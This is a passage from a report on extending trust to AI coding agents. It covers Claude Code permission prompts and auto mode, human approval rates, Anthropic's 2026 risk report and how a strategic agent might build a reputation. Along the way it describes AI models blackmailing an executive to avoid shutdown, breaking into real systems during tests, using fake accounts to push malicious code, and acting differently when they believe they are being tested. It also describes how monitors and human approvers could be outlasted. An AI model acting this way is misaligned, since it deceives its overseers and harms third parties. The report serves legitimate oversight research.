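Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, may have to approve dozens or hundreds of its actions a day while they work on something else. The doctors in Utah's trial, by contrast, check prescription renewals as a separate job. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page. The developer sees the proposed command and approves or refuses it.

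Developers' answers to permission prompts are evidence about the agent only if they read the commands, and Anthropic's data suggest that they often don't. When they do, a refusal suggests that Claude Code proposed something wrong, and a long run of approvals suggests that developers could trust it with that kind of command. They can act on this immediately by telling Claude Code not to ask again.

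### How often people stop a dangerous command

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too. To measure how well people check, somebody has to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic arranged this in a study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor:

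1. Each tester used the agent in a test environment. The testers knew that this was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.
2. Partway through the session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.
3. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage, because only the text had changed.
4. Anthropic compared the answers with those of its automated check on the same commands.

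The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check stopped 937, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. A strategic agent could exploit this decline by requesting approval for 50 harmless commands before a dangerous one.

The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. They would have caught about 16 if their misses were independent of the check's. Because the two tended to miss the same commands, using both gives less protection than their separate rates suggest. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

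With a catch rate this low, approvals can barely distinguish a safe agent from a dangerous one. Suppose that people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of all others, perhaps because they want the work done differently. Suppose also that the automated check blocks 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of others, a figure from an earlier Anthropic test. Two agents, one of which proposes dangerous commands ten times as often as the other, would then get these results:

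| Dangerous commands proposed | Commands people refuse | Commands the check blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.1% | 1.3% |

To have an 80% chance of telling the two agents apart, a company would need people's answers to about 500,000 prompts from each agent, or about 2,200 with the check. These figures are rough because they combine results from different groups of people and different versions of the check, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

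The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful. People can also do better in other settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds approve or refuse every action in a simulated day with an AI assistant. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants approved these 40.3% of the time (96 of 238) and refused the rest.

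Yan used only 18 prompts, and each described an action in plain language. Many of the unrequested actions were milder than a destructive command. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The catch rate therefore probably depends a lot on the kind of prompt and the workload, so a company can't assume its own approvers would catch either 13.6% or 60%.

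### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One likely reason is that a plan is easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and previews of file changes give approvers the most information, while most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on one line.

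A short command can have large effects that its text doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a setup script: the request to run it looks routine, but the script could contain any code. The paper examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do. Some reports involved both.

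People may also care more about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A developer who rejects a plan may just want something else built. The 39% figure is good evidence that people read plans, but it doesn't mean 39% of the plans were unsafe.

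### How auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer's own rules apply first. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would keep the most dangerous commands away from the classifier.
2. The agent can read files and edit most files in its working folder without review.
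3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else. It sees the developer's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A developer who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

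Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, an early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also have a selective labels problem. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

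In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. People who extend an agent's permissions because of past approvals can easily make the same mistake.

The first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because the agent could do damage through file edits that the classifier did not review.

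### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview for customers on its Team plan, announcing it in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. By November, it was the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, though users and administrators can choose another mode.

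Before the August change, Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That baseline is sensible if most people would otherwise click through, but it is low. In its earlier engineering article, Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he pointed out that the check had let through 11% of the planted commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

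Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

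This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study because Anthropic was assessing its own product, a model did the grading, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode. If developers switched to manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common serious harm is across all sessions. Suppose Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm in flagged sessions would then affect 0.063% of all manual sessions (1% × 6.3%) and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions (3% × 2.4%), so auto mode would look slightly worse. The article doesn't give the real flagging rates.

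### Earned trust or habit

Many users had turned off permission prompts before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users.

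Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, along with a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this interpretation. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115. About 32% of the survey respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times.

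The same study supports the other explanation, that people get used to clicking "yes". About a third of the participants asked about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another admitted to reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign that the user wants such requests approved automatically in future.

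The rise in interruptions shows that experienced users are paying attention, but perhaps not to danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more corrections. The people who reached 750 sessions within about five months of signing up were very heavy users, who may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

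If people gave agents autonomy based on evidence, we would expect them to give more of it for some kinds of work than for others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers on 11 activities, from writing documentation to security work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave, while average differences between activities explained only 2%. Most of the variation was unexplained, so individual developers may still distinguish between activities in their own ways.

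Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny and showed no sign of making up for it with other safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely.

People also grant permissions much broader than the record they are based on. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow certain commands automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same as letting it run any command. A developer might write such a rule after approving 30 harmless Python scripts, but those scripts provide little evidence about a script that deletes a database.

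Both explanations are probably true of many users. A developer who has seen 50 harmless commands has a reason to relax, but by the 3/n formula, that record only makes it likely that fewer than 6% of commands are dangerous, so even sincere trust can easily go further than the evidence.

### What belongs in the agent's track record

An approval records that somebody let the agent act (D = 1), not that the action turned out well (Y = 0). To learn the outcome, the company has to check later whether the right files changed and nothing else broke. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited agents' actions. Even Anthropic doesn't observe what happens to the work after a session, so it infers success from signs such as passing tests and saved code.

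A blocked command never runs, so its outcome is unknown and the bounds for refused bail cases apply to it too. The record is harder to interpret because the agent often tries another approach, so a session that ends well doesn't show that the blocked command was safe. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests while fixing a bug. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The log should therefore link each refusal to what the agent did next.

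Planted commands measure the approver, because the agent never proposed them, but they can also help a company interpret the agent's record. Suppose that in one month developers refuse three commands that an expert later judges dangerous. If developers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, the agent probably proposed about 22, and about 19 of them ran. With only three refusals, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 64. The estimate also assumes that real dangerous commands are as easy to spot as the planted ones, and they are probably harder. A promotion rule based only on how rarely people corrected the agent would miss the dangerous commands that developers approved, and would favour agents whose approvers had stopped reading the commands.

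The company with the invoice agent could test its approvers in the same way. It would occasionally put a forged change of bank details into their queue and block any resulting payment. About 100 planted requests would be enough to estimate the share that approvers catch to within 10 percentage points. The company should spread them over the day, because approvers might be much more likely to catch a forgery in the first few requests of the morning than in the fiftieth.

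Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. People missed 86% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, but a reviewer with time to work out the effects of one important change is in a very different position from a developer clicking through prompts. Having fewer prompts won't be enough by itself, because the testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The reviewer also needs to see what the change would do and whether anyone could undo it. The study didn't test this kind of review, so a company that relies on it should plant some dangerous changes there too, to see whether reviewers catch them.

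## Anthropic's 2026 risk report: from everyday conduct to high-stakes conduct

Anthropic also runs its Claude models inside the company, where a model that worked against its developers could do far more damage than one that deletes a customer's files. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developers did not intend. The assessment mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall.

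Nobody has seen either model turn down a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has to predict what they would do with one from their behavior in ordinary work and in tests, much as a company would have to predict how its invoice agent would handle payments from how it sorts invoices.

### Why Anthropic rated the risk as low

Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophic harm, which fall into pairs:

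- doing poor work on safety research, or deliberately sabotaging it
- planting flaws in code, or in training data, to help a later misaligned model
- copying itself to outside computers, or running unnoticed on Anthropic's own
- undermining the work of other AI developers, or the decisions of governments

It then splits misalignment into three kinds. For each, the risk is the chance that such misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the chance that safeguards fail to stop it:

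| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Chance that safeguards fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Low when combined with expected harm | (combined) | Low |

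A strategic agent is hard to place in this table because it would have a hidden aim in every situation but do harm in only a few.

The low ratings depend heavily on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate models and limit the harm they do. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment, but this is good evidence that there is none only if the models lack such abilities, since models that had them could hide it.

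The report's argument uses evidence from everyday conduct and tests in several places. Anthropic saw no severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models trained in similar ways. When it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, they misbehaved in ways that were easy to spot. Its alignment tests also gave the current models many opportunities to misbehave.

For reversible harm inside the company, Anthropic adds an argument from monitoring. A misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of its attempts would happen where the company monitors it, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff could then limit the damage. If the monitors caught half of all attempts, independently of one another, a model that tried ten times would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping notice every time, but a model that waited for one good opportunity would have a 1 in 2 chance. In its pilot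 risk report, Anthropic (2025) similarly found strong reassurance against harm that requires long and reliable execution, but less against harm from one-off actions, which would include a payment to a thief.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. It also had Claude review the assessment, which could expose errors in the reasoning but can't show whether Claude is strategic, because a strategic model would have an incentive to make the assessment look sound.

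According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

### METR's review

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

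This matters for promoting an agent on its record, since an agent that is safe because it couldn't carry out a serious attack becomes less safe as it improves, even if its conduct stays the same. Companies usually give an agent more freedom because it has become more capable, which is when this reason for trusting it weakens.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. An assessment that most dangerous models would pass provides little information. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and an assessment rates 95% of the safe models and 60% of the dangerous ones as low-risk. Of the models rated low-risk, 3.2% would still be dangerous, which is only about a third lower than the original 5%.

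Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR describes the review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions and METR changed no conclusions.

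Anthropic's search for past incidents also shows how a record can look cleaner than it is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

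In March, between that incident and its discovery, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and counted weeks of public deployment without major incidents as evidence of safety. The January incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict that record, but it shows that seven months can pass before a developer learns of a serious failure. METR had previously relied on limited capability and experience with earlier models in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

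Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that the field has no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

### Conduct that has to be right the first time

Better benchmarks would still leave dangerous situations untested. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on giving AIs safe motivations, calls the basic difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He distinguishes safe situations, which developers can use for training and testing, from dangerous ones, in which the AI really could escape human control. Developers need the AI to behave well in the dangerous situations, but testing this directly would mean giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe.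 If it took that chance, they could not correct the mistake and try again.

This is the missing-outcomes problem from bail and lending, but the experiment that solved it for lenders is too dangerous to run here. A lender can approve 100 loans it would normally refuse and absorb the losses from defaults, whereas Anthropic can't let a model take over 100 data centres to measure how often it returns control.

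Carlsmith doesn't think the leap is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the Moon without a practice landing. The AI also has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. But he sees several things that make the leap harder for AI:

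- People may be unable to judge the AI's behaviour even in safe situations, for example when it takes many complicated actions in a field they don't understand.
- Developers may recognise bad behaviour and still fail to train it away.
- Some situations are safe but unavailable. Nobody can yet test how a model would behave after someone had really cured cancer.
- The AI may be trying to mislead the people who test it.
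- Nobody fully understands how the model works inside.

Safe tests also become scarcer as models improve. For example, a test on a computer connected to the internet becomes dangerous once a model can hack.

According to Carlsmith, getting through one dangerous situation safely is evidence that the approach works, but each new kind of dangerous situation requires another first attempt. For example, a year of handling payments well does not show what an agent would do with the passwords to the whole accounting system.

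He considers deliberate deception the hardest of these problems. A model that training accidentally rewarded for cheating on some tasks might still behave acceptably when the stakes are high. A model that is hiding its intentions leaves much less room for error, because it tries to act just like a safe AI and would pass every behavioural test if it were good enough at this.

### How a strategic agent builds a reputation

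Economists have studied this kind of deception between people. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel models a decision-maker who repeatedly takes advice, on decisions of varying importance, from someone who may be a friend or an enemy. A friend always gives honest advice, while an enemy gains by misleading the decision-maker but loses all influence once caught. The enemy therefore does best by being honest about small matters and saving the lie for a decision important enough to justify losing that influence.

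The same reasoning applies to an AI agent. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that its agent is reliable and never fails, a 15% chance that it is careless and fails on 1% of tasks, and a 5% chance that it is strategic and behaves perfectly until the stakes are high. The agent then completes 500 low-stakes tasks without a failure.

| Type of agent | Chance before | Chance of 500 clean tasks | Product | Chance after |
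| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | 80% | 100% | 80% | 94.0% |
| Careless | 15% | 0.66% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Strategic | 5% | 100% | 5% | 5.9% |

The careless agent's chance of a clean record is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 150. Dividing each product by their total, 85.1%, gives the last column. The strategic share rises to 5.9% because the clean record rules out almost all the careless agents but none of the strategic ones. Another 50,000 clean tasks would leave the share at 5.9%, since strategic and reliable agents are equally likely to produce them.

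The record can make the first high-stakes task look slightly more dangerous. If a careless agent would fail on that task 1% of the time and a strategic agent would certainly betray the company, the chance of trouble rises from 5.15% before the 500 tasks to 5.88% after them. The 5% starting chance that the agent is strategic is invented, and a company might reasonably start with a much lower figure, but clean low-stakes tasks will not reduce whatever figure it chooses.

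Small stakes can still separate good partners from bad ones if the bad ones are impatient. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) model partners who don't know each other's intentions and raise the stakes over time. A partner who intends to betray the other has to choose between a small gain now and a larger one later that may never come.

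A simplified version shows what this depends on. Suppose a betrayal on a routine task is worth 1 unit to the agent and a betrayal on a payment is worth 100. After each task, there is a 1% chance that the company replaces the agent for unrelated reasons. If the agent must complete k clean tasks before it can make payments, waiting is worth 100 × 0.99ᵏ on average, which is more than 1 unit if k is at most 458. With a probation of 100 tasks, waiting is worth about 37 units, so the strategic agent behaves. With a probation of 500, waiting is worth 0.66 units, so the agent does better by betraying the company on a routine task. The company then loses little and learns that the agent is strategic.

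If a betrayal on a payment were worth 10,000 units, the probation would have to last more than 900 tasks. The stakes should therefore rise slowly relative to how impatient the agent is. A sudden jump from sorting invoices to unlimited payments gives a strategic agent the strongest incentive to behave well until the jump and then betray.

It isn't clear that AI agents would behave as this model assumes. An agent that wanted control of the company's systems might gain nothing from cheating on an invoice, in which case a probation period handling invoices wouldn't tempt it to cheat. Frequent model updates should make an agent impatient, since it may be replaced before it can get the large payoff, but not if it expects its successor to have the same aims. Two of Anthropic's eight routes to harm involve a model helping a later one. Probation also depends on the company noticing small betrayals.

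### Do models act differently when they think a situation is real?

A strategic agent has to tell real opportunities from tests, so researchers have studied whether current models do this and change their behaviour accordingly. The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), which put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version of this scenario, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

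In a follow-up, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to think first about whether the situation was a test or real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was a test. A tester who saw only runs that the model called tests would measure less than an eighth of the blackmail rate found in runs it called real.

However, the model decided for itself in each run whether the situation was real; the researchers did not assign that belief at random. The reasoning that led it to call the situation real may also have led it towards blackmail, and runs in which it noticed that the story was contrived might have gone differently for other reasons too.

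Later models do better on these scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and another in which a model could leak confidential files to a competitor. Every model refused to leak the files, and the models refused or hedged in the blackmail scenario. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios. Anyone training a model since 2025 could have read the originals, so a refusal may show only that the model learned to handle a well-known test.

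Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested is also unreliable. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether agents would help cover up fraud and violent crime, then repeated the test ten times with each of four models, asking whether they were in an evaluation or a deployment. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently concluded that it was in an evaluation. GPT-5.2 did so seven times and was unsure three times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 each gave no indication nine times out of ten. In some transcripts, the models took the question itself as a sign of a test, so the researchers could not tell whether test-awareness explained the good behaviour in the original experiment.

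Researchers can avoid this problem by scanning transcripts for suspicions of being tested that models raise unprompted, but the scan can flag cases wrongly. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used a language model to do the scanning, and when the researchers checked by hand, the cases it had flagged in models other than Claude were ambiguous or false alarms. Even so, such suspicions have stopped one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

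A better experiment changes the model's belief about whether it is being tested and observes how its behaviour changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with a model that produces a recognisable marker when it responds to signs of a test, even if it doesn't mention them. Telling the model in its instructions that the situation was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because people can also test a deployed model. So telling an agent "this payment is live" may not convince it that nobody is testing it.

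*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) altered two models' internal activity to suppress awareness of being tested. If the models had been hiding a wish to protect themselves from replacement, their self-preservation scores should have risen, but neither score did. This is evidence against strategic behaviour in those two models, on that one measure. The researchers could not interpret Claude Haiku 4.5's result as confidently. Its self-preservation score was low, at 12.7%, but its reasoning showed signs of test-awareness 42.6% of the time, so it may have been well-behaved or may have been acting that way for the test.

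Models might also adapt to tests because they are eager to please. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening features related to sycophancy in the open model GPT-OSS-20b raised its test-awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. A sycophantic agent's record would be a poor guide to its high-stakes conduct if it behaved well mainly because it thought a researcher wanted it to, even though such an agent has no plan to seize power later.

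In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. None of the studies had high external validity, meaning none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Uuk and colleagues judged strategic deception "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than the likelihood of deception. Like Carlsmith, they think responsible researchers may never be able to test convincingly for the most dangerous properties.

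### When the test itself was real

Sometimes a test has real consequences by accident. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake connected it to the real internet. In the blackmail experiment, Claude behaved better when it concluded it was in a test, but in a hacking exercise, a model that thinks every target is fake has less reason to hold back. A company therefore can't assume that its agent will be at least as careful in a sandbox as with real money, or the reverse.

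The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, intentionally connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet for a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. OpenAI's agents also reached outside systems during a test in July 2026, so tests are not always low-stakes.

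These incidents show how misleading an average can be. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. That is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. In AISI's 43 runs, the rate was about 1 in 5 (95% interval roughly 11% to 35%). The two rates cover different models and somewhat different kinds of failure, and most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach a real system. AISI's 43 runs are much better evidence than the 481 million transcripts for deciding whether to give Mythos 5 a hacking task and an internet connection.

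AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being evaluated, and these explanations support opposite conclusions about how much freedom to give the new models.

### Could a model keep up the pretence?

The calculation assumes a strategic agent that never makes a mistake, which is a demanding assumption for current models. They lose track of long tasks, respond differently to small changes in wording and sometimes write down reasoning that a strategic agent would hide. A model that was only pretending to be reliable would probably give itself away occasionally, so each task it completed without doing so would be some evidence that it was not pretending.

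Starting with the same 80%, 15% and 5%, the company can give the strategic agent some chance of revealing itself on each task:

| Chance that a strategic agent visibly slips on a task | Strategic share after 500 clean tasks | After 50,000 clean tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.04% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.6% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.9% | 5.6% |
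| Never | 5.9% | 5.9% |

A company can learn little from 500 invoices unless the agent slips often. A developer with millions of transcripts, such as Anthropic, can learn something even about a model that slips once in 100,000 tasks. Waiting before giving a new model more power also allows time for slips to appear. Anthropic, for example, plans to wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research.

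The recent incidents arguably support this view. A patient schemer would have had good reason not to attack real systems during a test, because the attacks drew attention and led Anthropic to search hundreds of millions of transcripts. The behaviour looks more like a model trying too hard to finish the task. But a model that hid its intentions well would not appear among the incidents.

Carlsmith defends this view in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues that people who treat every case of bad AI behaviour as a warning should also learn from the many cases of good behaviour, including in situations unlike those in training. When current models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons that people can recognise, such as finishing the task or being helpful. Carlsmith has yet to see a model go rogue to pursue some strange long-term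 goal of its own. He wrote this shortly before joining Anthropic and was speaking only for himself.

Carlsmith expects Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI built with current methods would kill everyone, to reply that the situations that matter most differ in kind from everyday ones. He also thinks it is premature to take casual comfort from current models' good behaviour. His more limited hope is that if somewhat more capable models follow instructions about as reliably as current ones do, people could safely use them for a great deal of work, including research on making their successors safe.

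The table also shows where this hope could fail. Only slips that the monitors notice count, so if the agent slips once in 1,000 tasks and the monitors notice 1 slip in 100, the relevant rate is 1 in 100,000, which falls between two rows of the table. More capable models will probably slip less often, and they may get better at recognising when someone is watching. A clean record would then become less informative just as people wanted to rely on it for bigger decisions.

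### Evidence from inside the model

Evidence other than behaviour could separate a reliable agent from a strategic one before the strategic one slips. Suppose a test of a model's internal activity flags 90% of strategic agents and 10% of others. If the agent from the earlier calculation passes, the chance that it is strategic falls from 5.9% to about 0.7%, a drop that no number of clean invoices could produce.

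Researchers can already detect some things in a model's internal activity that its answers don't reveal, including information about whether it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell tests from real use. Rewriting the prompts made the model's own answers about which were tests less accurate than chance, but the probe still ranked the two kinds of prompt correctly at least 98% of the time.

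A probe that detects test-awareness does not detect bad intentions, since a perfectly honest model may also notice that it is in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that probes may detect the format of a prompt instead of the model's beliefs about it.

The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows the real values of the 90% and 10% in the example. To measure how many strategic agents a test catches, researchers need confirmed strategic agents to try it on. They can train models to behave deceptively, as Anthropic did, but a test that catches those models may miss one that became deceptive another way.

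Carlsmith also considers building agents whose reasoning people can read, much as written memos can reveal how a corporation makes decisions. This helps only if the written reasoning actually drives the agent's actions. Researchers can check by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the action changes, or by paraphrasing it to remove hidden messages. He expects such agents to perform somewhat worse. He thinks it may be too hard to fully understand a model's internals, and that a far more capable AI might use concepts people can't grasp. But partial understanding could still be useful, and AI systems might do much of the research.

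A company that uses an agent through its developer's online service usually can't inspect the model's internal activity, so it has to rely on what the developer publishes. This is one reason Cotra wants evidence about risk to be transparent. The public version of the risk report did not include the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, so a company that read only that version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

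## Proposed promotion rules for AI agents

Utah's rule is for prescription renewals, and the FAA's is for aircraft engines. Several researchers have proposed rules for AI agents more generally, but none of their papers reports using one to promote an agent in real work.

### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does:

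1. **Operator:** the user plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for advice.
4. **Approver:** the user steps in only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
5. **Observer:** the user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else.

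They treat the level as a design choice, separate from what the agent can do. A company could run its invoice agent at level 5 for sorting and level 4 for payments.

The framework doesn't specify what record would justify moving an agent up a level, but Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent operates. To get one, the developer would have to show that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The certificate would therefore be evidence that the agent asks for approval when it should, but not that it is ready to act without approval.

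They also suggest measuring how much help an agent needs by having it try a set of tasks alone, then with more and more help until it reaches a pass mark. But the pass mark is for accuracy or completed tasks, so an agent could reach level 5 even if its few failures were very damaging.

### A separate record for each skill

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, supply the missing conditions. Their agent starts each skill by only observing people at work. After a set number of sessions, a person can let it into the first of three tiers:

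| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox | Produces isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Prepares outputs for real use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Acts alone under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

To decide on later promotions, the company divides the agent's outputs for that skill into windows of N consecutive outputs and calculates the correction rate:

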